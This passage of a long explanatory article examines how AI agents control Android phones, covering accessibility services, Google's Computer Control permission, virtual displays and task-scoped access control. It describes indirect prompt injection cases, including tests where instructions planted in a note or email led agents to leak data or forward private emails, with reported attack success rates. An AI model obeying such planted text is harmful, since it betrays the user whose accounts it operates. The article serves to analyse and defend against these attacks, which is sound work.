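# Limited permissions and isolated displays for AI agents on phones

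## How phone agents work and why accessibility access is too broad

A phone agent is an AI system that carries out a user's request by operating or calling apps on a phone. The user types or speaks the request in ordinary language, and the agent opens apps, reads their screens, and taps and types until the task is done. Google has demonstrated one, and in China the Doubao Mobile Assistant and Honor's YOYO work similarly.

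A phone agent needs to control apps that other companies wrote, but Android does not normally let one app control another. Many agents have gained this control through an accessibility service, which is meant for disabled users and can read other apps' screens and act in them. Others rely on privileged permissions, which Android reserves for software that the phone maker or the platform has approved. Both routes have tended to give the agent access to nearly every app on the phone, whatever the user asked it to do. Google and several phone makers have since turned to narrower forms of access.

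### The loop and the powers it needs

A user might ask a phone agent to "reorder last week's groceries and text my flatmate the delivery time". The first half of this request resembles an example in Google's *Android Computer Control*, the developer guide to an Android framework that lets a preinstalled assistant operate chosen apps. A person would need a few minutes of tapping to do both tasks. An agent that works through the screen does much the same tapping, one step at a time, in a loop.

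Google's documentation for Computer Use, a tool for building such agents on its Gemini models, describes four steps. The developer's program sends the model the user's request and a screenshot. The model returns a proposed action, such as clicking at given coordinates or typing text. The program performs the action. It then sends the model a new screenshot and receives the next action. For the groceries, the first screenshot might show the home screen, and the first action might be a tap on the grocery app's icon. Some rounds later, the screenshot might show a list of past orders, and the action might be a tap on a reorder button.

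Schmid (2026) built this loop for an emulated Android phone in *Controlling Android with Gemini 3.7 Flash and 150 lines of Python*. The script took each screenshot through the Android Debug Bridge (ADB), a developer tool for sending commands to a phone from a computer. The model returned positions on a grid from 0 to 999 in each direction, and the script converted them into pixels and sent the tap. When Schmid told it to play Wordle in the browser, the model closed two pop-ups that covered the board, then solved the puzzle on its second guess. Nothing in the loop was specific to Wordle, and the website's makers did not have to cooperate. Working through the screen is appealing because an agent can at least attempt any app that a person can use.

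The steps require different kinds of access to the phone. To capture the screen, the agent must be able to read another app's display. Choosing an action requires no access to the phone, but Google's version reaches the model over the web, so each screenshot leaves the device with everything visible on the screen. To act, the agent must be able to send taps and text to another app as if the user had entered them. Because the agent captures the screen again after every action, it needs read access for the whole task.

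Google advises developers to run Computer Use agents inside a virtual machine or container and to keep them away from sensitive data. That advice is hard to follow for the grocery request, because the agent needs the order history, the saved card and the flatmate's number, which are all in apps on the user's own phone, where the user is already logged in.

### The boundary between apps

Android keeps apps apart with a sandbox. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Application Sandbox*, the system gives each app its own user ID and runs it in its own process, and the kernel (the core of the operating system) enforces the separation. Unix used the same method to separate the users of a shared machine. If an app tries to read another app's data, or to dial the phone without permission, the attempt fails. An app generally has to exploit a flaw in the kernel to break out of the sandbox.

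An app that needs more than its own sandbox must hold permissions, and Google's *Permissions on Android* divides these into several types:

- Normal permissions carry very little risk, and the system grants them automatically when the user installs the app.
- Runtime permissions, also known as dangerous permissions, cover things such as contacts, location and the microphone. The app has to ask the user in a pop-up.
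- Special permissions protect particularly powerful operations, such as drawing over other apps. The user can switch many of them on or off in the system settings.
- Signature permissions go only to an app that carries the same signing certificate as the app or operating system that defines the permission. The user cannot hand one to an ordinary download.

Phone makers' own assistants use permissions that ordinary apps cannot get, and the permission required for Computer Control is restricted in the same way. No permission available to ordinary apps grants control of just one other app, such as a grocery app. An app can ask the user for access to the contacts list, but the sandbox stops it from reading the order history in another company's app.

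An accessibility service reaches other apps through their interfaces. Google's *Create an accessibility service* describes software, such as a screen reader, that runs in the background, inspects what is on the screen and interacts with apps on the user's behalf. The service works from the accessibility tree, a structured description of the buttons, lists and text on display. It can click, scroll, swipe and press system controls such as Back. The kernel still protects each app's files, but the service can read and press whatever the user could. Kalysch, Bove and Müller (2018), in *How Android’s UI Security is Undermined by Accessibility*, concluded that the sandbox's protection fades away once a service has nearly the user's own access to the interface.

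The user grants all this access at once. In Google's tutorial *Developing an Accessibility Service for Android*, the user turns the service on in the settings and sees a dialog about observing the user's actions, retrieving window content and performing gestures. The dialog doesn't let the user limit these abilities to particular apps.

Android has some limits on accessibility services, but they don't help the user much. A developer can configure a service to listen only to particular apps, as Google's reference page notes, but the developer chooses this limit, and the service can change its configuration while it runs. Google's list of error codes also includes one for a screenshot that failed because the window held secure content, but this protection depends on each app's maker having marked the window as secure. Kalysch and colleagues tried their attacks on the 1,100 most downloaded apps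 in Google's store and found 99.25% of them vulnerable to at least one. They tested Android 6 to 8.1, so the figure doesn't show how vulnerable apps are on current phones. Google cannot remove accessibility services' broad access without breaking screen readers, which must be able to read other apps to be of use to blind people.

### The Project Astra prototype

The first phone agent that Google showed in public controlled the phone through accessibility access. It was part of Project Astra, a research prototype of a general assistant, and Google demonstrated it at its developer conference on 20 May 2025. Android Authority's *Google shows off its next-gen AI assistant that can control your Android* (2025) describes the demonstration, in which a man with a faulty bicycle brake asks for help. The agent opens the manual, scrolls to the page on brakes, then opens YouTube and scrolls through the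 results to a suitable video. A screen-recording indicator showed in the corner, and marks on the screen traced each simulated tap and swipe. By the end of December, Google had still not delivered its complete vision of Gemini controlling a phone (9to5Google, 2025).

In October, Android Authority's *Android’s new Computer Control feature shows the Rabbit R1 was ahead of* (2025) explained how the prototype worked. Google had built it from two existing Android interfaces, using both in ways their designers had not intended. MediaProjection recorded the screen, and the accessibility interface supplied the taps and swipes.

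Both worked on the screen in the user's hand. The recording captures whatever is on display, and taps land there too, so the target app (the app that the agent operates for the user) has to stay in front until the agent has finished. If the user switches away to read a message, the recording no longer shows the app. The agent was also slow, and Google ran the agent's part of the video at double speed. Android Authority pointed out that a notification, an incoming call or an alarm could interfere with the screen analysis or the input. For example, if a call screen appears between the screenshot and the tap, the tap may hit the wrong button.

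These problems didn't matter in the demonstration, where the man's hands were busy with a bicycle, but they matter a lot to someone who wants to use the phone while the agent orders groceries. Computer Control avoids them by running the target app on a virtual display, a screen that exists only in software. Sharing the screen is also a privacy problem. A friend's text that arrives mid-task and makes the agent tap the wrong thing also appears in the next screenshot.

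Google's app store bars most developers from using the accessibility interface to build apps that start, plan and carry out actions autonomously. Google's *Preview*, a policy notice, restated the ban with effect from 28 January 2026. The stated reasons are that such an app can change settings without permission, get round Android's privacy controls, and act without the user's knowledge or consent. Apps must also use a more narrowly scoped interface wherever one will do. Google's *Use of the AccessibilityService API* exempts verified tools whose core purpose is to help people with disabilities, but not a general voice assistant that happens to help some of them. The ban is a condition of distribution through the store, so it doesn't restrict an accessibility service that a user has installed from elsewhere.

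### Least privilege and the confused deputy

The principle of least privilege holds that a program should run with the least authority its job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder put it forward in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, and it is the usual standard for judging authority in computer security.

The grocery request requires only a few actions in two apps. In the grocery app, the agent has to read one past order, fill a basket, pick a delivery slot and pay with the stored card. In the messaging app, it has to find one contact and send one message. Only the delivery time has to pass from the first app to the second, and the whole task takes minutes.

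Full accessibility control covers far more. The same service could open the user's other conversations, email account or banking app and read what it found. It could read a login code as it arrived in a notification. Google's declaration form for developers lists bank account numbers, health information, emails, photos, calendar events and browsing history among the data that an app might collect through this interface. The service could also buy something else, message someone else or change the phone's settings, and it would keep this access until the user switched it off.

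Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Gods and Broken Screens*, argue that privileged agents such as Doubao's have the same fault, because any agent that works from the screen must see all of it, which exposes unrelated messages and apps to the model. They call this violation of least privilege inherent. That fits the agents they considered but seems too strong as a general claim, since it holds only while the agent and the user share one screen.

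Permissions that an agent doesn't need for its task can still do harm, because an agent asked only to order groceries could be directed to the user's bank app through indirect prompt injection. In this attack, the agent reads text in a page, message or app as data but obeys it as an instruction. The attacker doesn't have to touch the phone or communicate directly with the agent, and only has to write something the agent will later read.

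*Not an A11y* (Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues, 2026) tested planted instructions on two agent frameworks that rely on the accessibility tree. In one test, the user asked for a summary of a grocery list, and the note containing the list included the phone's build number as an item to look up. An agent that followed the instruction opened the settings and put the number in its answer. The build number is harmless, but it stands in for sensitive information. In another test, the instruction appeared only in the accessibility tree, so a user watching the screen would have had no warning. Across all the attack types, MobileRun carried out the attacker's goal in 82% of trials with one model and 54% with the other. For Mobile-Use, the rates were 75% and 15%. Both models were open-weight and of moderate size, and a leading commercial model might well do better, but even a 15% failure rate is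 high for an agent that can reach a bank account.

Better models may not prevent prompt injection. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* reports the explanation given by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that a language model has no built-in distinction between data and instructions and only predicts the next piece of text from the text so far. The agency thinks developers may therefore never eliminate prompt injection entirely, and it describes these systems as an "inherently confusable deputy".

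A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into misusing its authority. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, a short 1988 account of a mishap at a computer timesharing company. The company's compiler, a program that customers ran on their own code, had permission to write in its home directory because it kept usage statistics there. Customers could also name a file to receive debugging output. One customer entered the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. Hardy argued that this happened because the compiler held authority from both the customer and the company, and could not indicate which it was using for which file. He proposed replacing the bare file name with a capability, a token that identifies one file and carries the right to write to it. Customers could then pass on only the rights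 they already had.

A phone agent with full accessibility control can be misused in the same way as the compiler. Whoever wrote the grocery note has no access to the phone, but can use the note to steer an agent that does. The potential damage depends on how much authority the agent has. The NCSC advises designers to assume that an attacker who gets text in front of the model can do anything the model's tools can do, and to constrain those tools with ordinary, predictable software as well as trying to filter out malicious text. On a phone, this advice supports scoped permissions, which are limited to named apps, actions, data or a period of time.

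Those limits are separate, and a design can get one right but neglect another. The first is which apps the agent may enter, here a grocery app and a messaging app. Confining it to those two would protect the banking app, but the agent could still order a hundred pounds' worth of steak, so a second limit covers which actions it may take and which of them need the user's approval first. An agent that must ask before it pays may still have read years of private messages to find the flatmate, so a third covers which data it can see and where those data go afterwards. A fourth is whether the agent's access ends when the text has been sent or lasts until the user revokes it. Finally, someone must be able to stop the agent partway, which requires knowing that it is running and having a control that works before the order goes through.

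## Permission for particular apps and tasks

Google's Computer Control limits which apps an assistant can operate by requiring it to name them before it starts. Android has not always enforced this list equally strictly, because Google has changed both the code and the consent that goes with it.

### How Computer Control grants access

The assistant first needs a permission called ACCESS_COMPUTER_CONTROL. Google's developer guide describes this permission as privileged and reserves the framework for assistants preinstalled by the phone maker. Android gives the permission only to apps whose signing certificates are on a list inside the operating system. This rule appears in a public copy of Android's source code from the e Foundation, which develops its own version of Android, although the permission had a slightly different name at that point. Users cannot add certificates to the list, so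 they cannot give the permission to an agent they download from another company.

The assistant then requests a session and names up to six target apps, which it will operate one after another. According to Google's guide, Android allows one active session at a time. utzcoz (2026) examined the source code in March and found a limit of five, so Google may have lowered it since.

Almost any app can be a target. The code in the e Foundation's copy requires the app to have a screen that opens from the phone's launcher. Developer notes elsewhere in that copy rule out the permission controller, the system component where users grant permissions to apps. An agent that could operate it could approve its own requests.

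The request opens a dialog whose appearance the assistant can't control. In Google's code for Android 17, the dialog belongs to a separate system component with its own permission for managing consent. According to utzcoz, the dialog has a defence against tapjacking, in which a malicious app covers a button with something harmless so that the user presses the button unknowingly. Android also neutralises any formatting code in the assistant's name, which an app might use to change how the dialog reads.

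utzcoz found three buttons in the dialog: Allow, Don't Allow and Always Allow. The first approves a single session. After Always Allow, later sessions start without a dialog. Once the user has agreed, the assistant can start operating the target apps on a virtual display.

### What the user agrees to

Google calls this ability screen automation in Gemini. 9to5Google's *Android 16 QPR3 adds ‘Screen automation’ on Pixel 10 for ‘computer use’* describes the setting as it first appeared, in the list of special app permissions in a beta version of Android 16. Only the Google app, which runs Gemini, could have the permission. The user could choose to always allow screen automation, refuse it, or have the phone ask every time, which was the default. Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*, a help page for the released feature, lists the same three choices in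 Gemini's own settings.

The choice applies to the assistant as a whole. The wording 9to5Google found described the app as able to see and interact with other apps' screens, even in the background, but didn't name those apps. In the code utzcoz read, Always Allow likewise recorded one approval for the assistant, so a user who pressed it while ordering groceries would also have approved a later session in a taxi app.

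The assistant could also add to its list of target apps. An early version of Computer Control refused to launch any app that the assistant had not named at the start, but a later change in the e Foundation's copy of the code removed this restriction. Even under the strict setting, which otherwise confines a session to its target apps, Android would add a new app to the permitted list when the assistant tried to launch it. The developers explained in a code comment that the assistant could extend the list while the user's consent was general, and that they meant to remove this ability once users consented to each target app.

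A list that the assistant can extend still prevents some accidents. If a link in the grocery app would open a browser that the assistant never requested, Android can block it. The list offers much less protection against prompt injection. An instruction planted in a product review might lead the assistant to launch the banking app, which Android would then treat as one more target. Any remaining protection would have to come from the assistant's own software.

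Google appears to be moving towards consent for each app. Its developer guide now describes a dialog that appears the first time the framework tries to interact with a target app and covers the apps in the request. In *Android’s Agentic Future*, a statement of its security principles, Google promises that Gemini can reach only the apps that the user allows. It also promises a setting for turning on automation in specific apps "later this year" (2026). Until that setting arrives, users have few ways to review or withdraw approval for individual apps.

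Newer Android interfaces have the parts needed to control agents' access to individual apps. Google's *API Diff Specification* (2026), dated 28 August, lists them among the additions in version 37.2. *AppInteractionManager* describes settings screens that show which apps an agent can access and which agents can access an app. The user can manage each pairing separately, so one assistant could have access to the grocery app while another did not.

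An agent can also open a session for one conversation with the user, as Google's *AppInteractionSession* explains. The user's consent can last for the whole session, so an agent that returns to the grocery app during the same task doesn't have to ask again. Android closes the session after a maximum time. If the task turns out to need another app, the agent can request it partway through, using the interface in Google's *AppInteractionSession.UpdateParams*. The same August release lets agents call AppFunctions, the functions that apps offer to agents, within such a session, according to Google's *Class android.app.appfunctions.AppFunctionManager* (2026). But the reference pages for the manager and the session do not mention Computer Control, so it is unclear whether these settings will also apply to screen automation.

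### Apps, tasks and actions

Even if the user has approved only the grocery app, the agent enters it logged in as the user. According to Google's guide, Computer Control works with an app's existing local data. The agent needs this access to find last week's order and repeat it, but the same access lets it open every earlier order, the saved delivery addresses and the page of payment cards. Past orders may include medicines or a pregnancy test, and the addresses may include relatives' homes. Even if the app hides most of a card's digits, the agent can still spend money with the card.

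The agent's actions are also unrestricted inside an app that the user has approved. Google warns on its help page that a malicious instruction could make Gemini place an order without confirmation, change the delivery address or send messages through an app's chat function.

Permission for an app therefore covers much more than permission for a task. Permission for the grocery task would cover only the few steps needed to reorder the groceries and send the text message, and would end once the message was sent. Permission for an action is narrower still and would cover a single step, such as paying the grocery shop £62. Approving every tap could take the user as much effort as doing the shopping themselves, so approval for single actions makes most sense for the few that are costly or hard to undo.

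Google's new sessions partly provide permission for a task, since the user's consent can end with the conversation. They limit which apps an agent can use and for how long, but an agent allowed into the grocery app for ten minutes can still read old orders during that time.

Android cannot easily restrict an agent that works through the screen to particular actions within an app. The operating system can detect which app is open and where the agent tapped, but it generally cannot determine whether the tap changed an address or scrolled down a list. According to Google's help page, Gemini is designed to keep to the apps and actions relevant to the task, but this depends on Gemini identifying them correctly. Enforcing this restriction from outside the model would require software that can identify what the user asked for and what each action will do.

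### Deriving permissions from the request

Cai, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Who Grants the Agent Power?*, proposed tying permissions to the user's task instead of to the agent. They call this task-centric access control, and they built a prototype called AgentSentry. It works in several steps:

1. AgentSentry turns the user's command into a structured description of the task.
2. It uses predefined security templates to produce a temporary set of rules for that task.
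3. It intercepts every action that the agent attempts and blocks the action unless a rule explicitly allows it.
4. It withdraws the permissions when the task ends.

Each rule has the form (Agent, Resource, Operation, Context) → {Allow, Deny}. The resource can be as narrow as emails from one sender. The operation might be reading or writing, and the context limits the rule to one task for as long as that task lasts. If the task is to order groceries, one rule might allow the assistant to read last week's order during that task. The assistant could not change an address without a rule that allows it to write to the address book.

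Cai and colleagues demonstrated AgentSentry on an emulated Android phone. The user asked an agent to register for an app, which required fetching a verification code from an email. An attacker had added an instruction to that email telling the agent to send the user's emails, including private information, to an outside address. Without AgentSentry, the agent followed the instruction and forwarded email. AgentSentry's temporary rules let the agent read emails from the expected domain but not send any, so AgentSentry blocked the attempt and the agent finished the registration.

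In the protected run, the agent still read the malicious instruction and tried to follow it. The defence worked because the rules came from the user's command and the agent could not override them. This is an advantage over relying on the model to spot an attack, but the rules blocked this attack only because registering for an app never requires sending email. The grocery request does require sending a message, so a rule that allowed messages in general would also allow a harmful one. The rule would have to name the flatmate as the recipient, and even then it might not control the message's content. An instruction to add expensive steak to the basket would be even harder to block, because filling the basket is part of the task.

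The demonstration also avoided the problem of interpreting screen taps. AgentSentry intercepted a request labelled as sending an email, which is easy to compare with a rule. A screen-based agent would send the email by tapping a position on the display, and AgentSentry would have to work out what the tap meant before applying the rule. Cai and colleagues' short paper doesn't explain how AgentSentry would do this reliably across apps.

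Aura, the phone operating system that Zou and colleagues propose, also derives permissions from the task, but adds a fixed upper limit. Each agent has a signed identity card that lists the most it may ever request, a set called S_max. A registry run by phone makers and other parties checks this list before signing it, and would refuse, for example, to let a calculator request the camera. When the agent plans a task, its language model reads the user's instruction and derives P_req, the smallest set of permissions needed for the current step. Aura then requires that

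P_req ⊆ S_max

Every permission the agent requests must already be on its signed list. If any is missing, Aura rejects the request immediately, without asking the user. If all are on the list but the agent does not currently hold one of them, Aura pauses the task and asks the user for consent. Aura makes these checks before sensitive operations such as payments, access to contacts or location, and sending data over the network.

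Suppose a shopping agent's S_max includes access to location, payments and the shop's website. A request for location and payments passes the check, and the user then decides whether to grant any of those permissions the agent doesn't already have. A request for location and contacts fails because contacts are not on the list. If the software enforcing the check is secure, neither a persuasive email nor a mistake by the model can add contacts to the list.

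### When the model misreads the request

Both designs need a program to work out what the user wants, and it can misinterpret the request. "Text my flatmate the delivery time" requires access to one contact and permission to send one message. A model might also request the whole conversation, perhaps to match the user's usual tone. It might also request too little, for example by leaving out permission to pay when the task is a reorder. Requesting too much is more dangerous than requesting too little, because the task may go smoothly and give the user no reason to check the permissions. Requesting too little is mostly a nuisance, since the task stops or the user has to answer another prompt.

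Aura's subset rule catches only some of these mistakes. It stops the calculator from reading contacts, since no calculator needs them. But a general assistant that operates everything itself must handle messages, calendars, shopping and travel, so its S_max has to be large, and the rule would allow it access to a whole conversation. Aura reduces this problem by giving each app its own agent with its own limit. That makes a narrow S_max more practical, but it still doesn't show which of a messaging agent's legitimate powers are needed for a particular request.

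The next safeguard is the user's consent, and its value depends on what the prompt shows. A request for access to messages would look reasonable for the grocery task whether it covered one contact or five years of conversations. A prompt that named the flatmate and showed the proposed text would give the user a better chance of noticing a mistake. According to Google's help page, Gemini sometimes shows an action plan that the user can correct before confirming. Showing how the assistant has understood the request is probably more useful than listing technical permissions, although people may still approve a plan without reading it.

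Aura also has a second language model compare sensitive actions with the original instruction and the steps so far. This could catch an agent that was asked to buy groceries but has started changing an address. It may help less when a request is ambiguous, because both models could misread it in the same way. For example, if a user with two flatmates asks the agent to "message my flatmate", a message to the wrong one would look consistent with the instruction.

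AgentSentry's templates limit errors in a different way. A misread request should lead to the wrong template rather than an arbitrary set of permissions, and a template for registering accounts would not include bank transfers. But somebody has to write templates for the tasks people request, including combinations such as buying groceries and sending a text message. Cai and colleagues tested one plainly worded request and one attack, but not what happens when the interpreter misunderstands the user. Their demonstration is good evidence that task-based rules can block an unauthorised action, but it is little evidence of how often a program would write the right rules in ordinary use.

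If the system fixes its rules from the user's command before the agent opens an email or web page, text in either cannot change them. This is harder when the command leaves out the details of the task. If a user asks an agent to "do whatever the school's letter says", the system must either grant broad permissions at the start or derive new ones after reading text from someone else. Asking the user again at that point is safer but adds another interruption.

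### Whether the app's developer must agree

Computer Control requires the user's permission but not that of the target app's developer. Google's *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system* states that developers who offer AppFunctions are "fully in control", while under Computer Control "the OEM-preloaded assistant is in control" (the OEM is the phone maker). Google's *The Intelligent OS* (2026) presented this arrangement to developers as an advantage because agents could reach their apps with no extra code. At launch, Google limited Gemini to selected food delivery, grocery and taxi apps in the United States and Korea.

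Google's developer guide describes no way for apps to opt out of Computer Control. It says an assistant may limit which apps it automates, but that decision belongs to the assistant's maker. One indirect way for developers to avoid automation is to make their app available as a Connected App, which Gemini reaches through a separate integration instead of screen automation. This replaces one form of access with another, and it applies only to Gemini.

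Developers can also try to block agents by technical means. In tests by Zou and colleagues, marking a window as secure stopped the Doubao agent from taking screenshots of it. This is a clumsy way to refuse an agent because it blocks ordinary screenshots too. Apps can also look for signs of automation, but Zou and colleagues point out that an app cannot reliably tell whether a tap came from a person or an agent. Developers may therefore have to choose between blocking useful agents and weakening defences against malware.

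There is a good case for treating the user's consent as sufficient. The user holds the account and could do every tap themselves, and people with disabilities already rely on software that operates apps without each developer's approval. Developers could also use a veto to protect their commercial interests at the user's expense. Zou and colleagues attribute the resistance of large apps such as WeChat and Taobao partly to agents bypassing recommendations and advertising. A shop's wish for customers to see its promotions is a weak reason to forbid them from having an agent reorder a product.

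Developers have better reasons as well. A bank needs to know whether its customer approved a transfer, and a shop has to deal with disputed orders. In a messaging app, the agent may read texts from people who never agreed to share them with an AI company, and the user cannot consent on their behalf. Google tells users on its help page that they are responsible for Gemini's actions, including unexpected purchases, but the shop still has to handle any refunds.

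Requiring both parties to agree to everything would protect these interests but would also let any large app shut out agents altogether. It seems better to let the user decide whether an agent may enter the account, and to give the app a reliable signal that an agent is acting. The app could then ask for a fingerprint before a payment, or refuse certain high-risk actions, without blocking an agent that is only checking a delivery time. Aura's signed identity cards would provide such a signal, but Google's guide to Computer Control does not describe one.

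Employers can also restrict automation on some phones. Bayton's *New in Android 17 for enterprise* explains that Android 17 blocks automation by default inside work profiles, which keep an employee's work apps separate from personal ones. Android allows automation by default on phones that a company fully manages, but an administrator can turn it off there, and also on the personal side of a phone that the company owns. Android thus already lets employers, but not app developers, refuse access to apps.

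### Agents from other companies

Only preinstalled assistants can use Computer Control, so an independent company cannot obtain ACCESS_COMPUTER_CONTROL for an agent that users download, even if the agent is careful and needs only the grocery app. Google also bars most developers from using accessibility services for autonomous agents in its app store. The company can distribute its agent outside the store and ask for accessibility access, or it can rely on a developer tool such as ADB. Zou and colleagues name AutoGLM and Mobile-Agent among the agents that use these routes. Customers must then give the agent wider access to the phone than Gemini needs for the same job. The restriction also gives Google and the phone makers an advantage over competitors.

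There is still a serious security case for the restriction. Android Authority's *Android’s new Computer Control feature shows the Rabbit R1 was ahead* (2025) explained that the restriction prevents regular apps from discreetly launching and controlling others in the background. A malicious app with accessibility access usually has to work on the screen the user is looking at, where the user may notice it, but Computer Control can operate an app out of sight. If any downloaded app could request Computer Control, a scammer would only need to persuade someone to press Always Allow, and scam victims often follow such instructions.

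However, the restriction does not directly protect against prompt injection. A signed assistant from a trusted phone maker reads the same emails and product reviews as any other agent, so an attacker can try to misdirect it in the same way. The restriction also leaves accessibility services in place, so a malicious developer can still try that route. Its main benefit is that Android does not open a second, less visible route to every developer.

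That benefit does not depend on preinstallation. Android's built-in list of certificates could include those of independent developers whose agents had passed a security review. According to utzcoz, AppFunctions already uses a similar list of approved agents, which can change without a new version of Android. Aura's registry would also accept developers after checks on their accounts and the permissions they requested. In each case, Google or the phone makers would probably still be judging their own competitors, so the reviews would need published criteria and a way to appeal.

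Consent for each app would make wider access safer, because a mistaken approval would expose one app instead of many. Google shows some signs of preparing for agents other than Gemini. Android Authority's *Android 17 QPR2 Beta 4 puts AI agents under supervision* (2026) describes a new settings page, found on 31 August, for agents that can access information or take actions within apps. The page was empty, but it prompted the user to install an agent, and its description did not appear to limit it to Google's own. Google has also said it wants third-party developers to build trusted agents on Android. Neither development gives those developers access to Computer Control, so users of independent agents, who have the most to gain from a narrower permission, cannot yet grant one.

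## Running apps on a separate virtual display

Once the user has given permission, Computer Control runs the target app on a virtual display, so the agent can reorder groceries while the user reads the news on the same phone. This removes the main inconvenience of the Project Astra prototype, which needed the user's own screen. It does less to limit what the agent can do, because the agent uses the same app and login as the user. Most of the protection comes from rules that Android applies to the display, and Google has changed those rules more than once.

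### From app streaming to Computer Control

Android had virtual displays before it had phone agents. Android 13, released in 2022, introduced the Virtual Device Manager, a system service that creates displays separate from the one the user sees. Google first used it for app streaming, in which an app runs on the phone but appears on another device. Android Authority gives the example of a phone app shown on a Chromebook.

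The Android Open Source Project's *Companion app streaming* describes how a phone streams an app to a laptop. After the user consents, the phone starts the app on a virtual display, or moves it there if it is already open. The phone then sends the contents of that display to the laptop as video. When the user types on the laptop, the phone delivers the input to the app as if the laptop's keyboard were attached to the phone. The app runs on the phone throughout, and continues in the background if the user closes the streamed window.

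A phone agent needs almost the same arrangement, but the assistant takes the place of the person at the laptop, receiving screenshots and sending back taps. Android groups the display, its input devices and the rules for using them into a virtual device. A code comment in the e Foundation's copy of Android defines a Computer Control session as a single trusted virtual display and the input devices that act on it.

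### How Android delivers one tap

Suppose the agent has to press the reorder button in the grocery app. Its session can start only while the phone is unlocked. According to utzcoz, Android then creates the virtual device, its display and three input devices: a touchscreen, a keyboard and a directional pad that also supplies the Back button. Android turns off animations on the display and hides the on-screen keyboard, presumably so that screenshots don't show the app mid-animation or partly covered.

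Android creates the display under the system's identity so that it counts as trusted. A trusted display can show other companies' apps and accept simulated input, which a display created by an ordinary app generally can't do. "Trusted" refers to the display's creator, and doesn't mean that the assistant or the content on the screen is safe.

The assistant now asks Android to launch the grocery app, and Android opens the app's usual first screen on the virtual display. The app draws its buttons and pictures into an area of memory that the assistant can read. Each time the assistant asks for a screenshot, it gets the latest frame. It can also read the display's accessibility tree, as an accessibility service does for the user's own screen. aospbooks' *CompanionDeviceManager and Virtual Devices*, part of an online book about Android's source code, covers how such displays work in general, and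 another chapter by aospbooks covers the screenshots.

The assistant passes the screenshot to its model, which for Gemini runs on Google's servers. The model might return an instruction to tap at (60, 200), which the assistant forwards to Android. Android's virtual touchscreen then produces two events at that point, one for a finger going down and one for the finger lifting, and the grocery app responds as it would to a real finger. Because the touchscreen belongs to the virtual display, the tap cannot land on the user's screen.

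To swipe, Android puts a virtual finger down, moves it in eleven steps 50 milliseconds apart, and lifts it. The movement starts fast and slows towards the end, as a person's might. Newer code enters text by inserting it directly into the selected field, while an older method converted it into key presses with a short delay between each.

The agent should then wait for the app to react before it takes another screenshot. In the code that utzcoz read in March, Android used a timer that treated the screen as settled 2 seconds after a tap, 2.5 seconds after a swipe and 3 seconds after an app launch. The developers had marked this as temporary. An order that took twenty taps would include at least 40 seconds of waiting if the agent waited the full delay each time. That would be tiresome on a shared screen, but with a virtual display the user can do something else while waiting.

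### The mirror that the user can touch

The user may want to check the basket before the order goes through, or to finish a step by hand. If the phone showed them the virtual display directly, resizing the window would change the display's dimensions, which can force the app to restart, as Android Authority explains. A restart could lose a half-completed form, and the agent's last screenshot would no longer match the screen.

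Computer Control avoids this by creating a second virtual display that mirrors the first. *Allow VDM mirror display creation with ACCESS_COMPUTER_CONTROL permission* (Pal, 2025) let holders of that permission create such displays. The grocery app stays on the original display, whose size does not change. The mirror shows a copy of the picture and cannot run apps of its own.

The mirror has its own virtual touchscreen, and Android converts each touch on it to the matching position on the original. If the mirror is half as wide and half as tall as the original, a touch at (100, 300) on the mirror becomes a touch at (200, 600) in the app. When the user enlarges the mirror, Android replaces the mirror's touchscreen with one of the new size, without interrupting the app.

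An assistant can show the mirror for viewing only or let the user's touches through. It can also hand over the app completely by moving it from the virtual display to the user's own screen. Google suggests a handover when the user has to confirm a transaction or acknowledge content.

Some interference is still possible with the mirror. For example, if the user removes an item from the basket just after the agent takes a screenshot, the other items move up and the agent's next tap may hit the wrong one. This happens mainly when the user chooses to join in, and an assistant can avoid it by pausing whenever the user takes control.

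### What the display separates

The agent's screenshots show only the virtual display, not the user's own screen or the apps open there. This removes the Project Astra prototype's privacy problem with incoming messages.

Android also separates input focus, which determines which window receives typing. According to aospbooks, each virtual display has its own focus, and the Computer Control code sets a further option that stops the agent's display from taking focus from the user's. The user can therefore write an email while the agent types a delivery note, without the text getting mixed up.

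An agent using the grocery app on the virtual display still works in the user's own account and with the phone's only copy of the app's data for that user, because the virtual display only changes where the app's windows appear. The app also keeps the permissions the user gave it earlier. If it can read the phone's location on the main screen, it can generally do so on the virtual display.

The app also uses the same network connection. When the agent presses the order button, the shop's server receives an order from the user's account, as it would if the user had pressed it. If the agent empties the basket, the user will find it empty. If it opens a conversation in a messaging app, the app may show the sender that the user has read the message. When a virtual display closes, Android destroys its windows, but this doesn't cancel an order or unsend a text.

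A virtual device's creator can also choose whether to separate sound, the camera and the clipboard, using policies described in aospbooks. To block the camera, Android connects the app to an external camera that doesn't exist. If an app is running on any virtual device, Android blocks the camera for the whole app, so the app may lose the camera on the main screen too. An app that needs to scan a barcode or photograph the user's face could then fail.

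### Separate profiles and virtual machines

A separate user profile would protect the user's data more than a virtual display does. Android stores each app's data separately for each profile, as it does with work profiles. If the agent had its own profile, the grocery app there would start logged out and with no order history. A malicious instruction in a product review could not lead the agent to the messages in the user's main profile, because the messaging app in the agent's profile wouldn't contain them.

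A virtual machine isolates apps more than a virtual display does because it runs a separate operating system. Apps on a virtual display share a kernel with every other app on the phone, and only the app sandbox separates them. According to aospbooks, Android's own virtual machines use processor features to enforce isolation beyond that sandbox, and some are isolated even from the phone's main operating system.

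Both have a disadvantage: the agent starts without the account that placed last week's order. The user could log in to the grocery app inside the profile or virtual machine, but the agent could then misuse that account as easily as it could on a virtual display. The user's other accounts would be safer, but the user would have to set up each app twice. Computer Control avoids the extra setup by giving the agent the user's existing apps, so it needs other rules to keep the agent out of apps it doesn't need.

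### The rules that make a display a boundary

A virtual display does not restrict an agent unless the operating system limits what can open on it. ByteDance's Doubao Mobile Assistant used a virtual display but also held broad system permissions. *Virtual Screen*, a guide to a phone automation tool, describes a script that answers WeChat messages on a background screen while the user watches TikTok videos. The display lets the script run without interrupting the user, but it does not limit the script's access to the messages.

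Ordinary links could also take an agent from one app to another. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Activity launch policy*, a new screen opens by default on the same display as the screen that launched it.

Android can prevent this because it checks every app screen that tries to open on a virtual display. The rule described by aospbooks either allows all apps except those on a list or blocks all apps except those on a list.

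Ramin, in *Implement ComputerControl Activity policy*, a change to Android's code, used this rule to create three policies for the same display:

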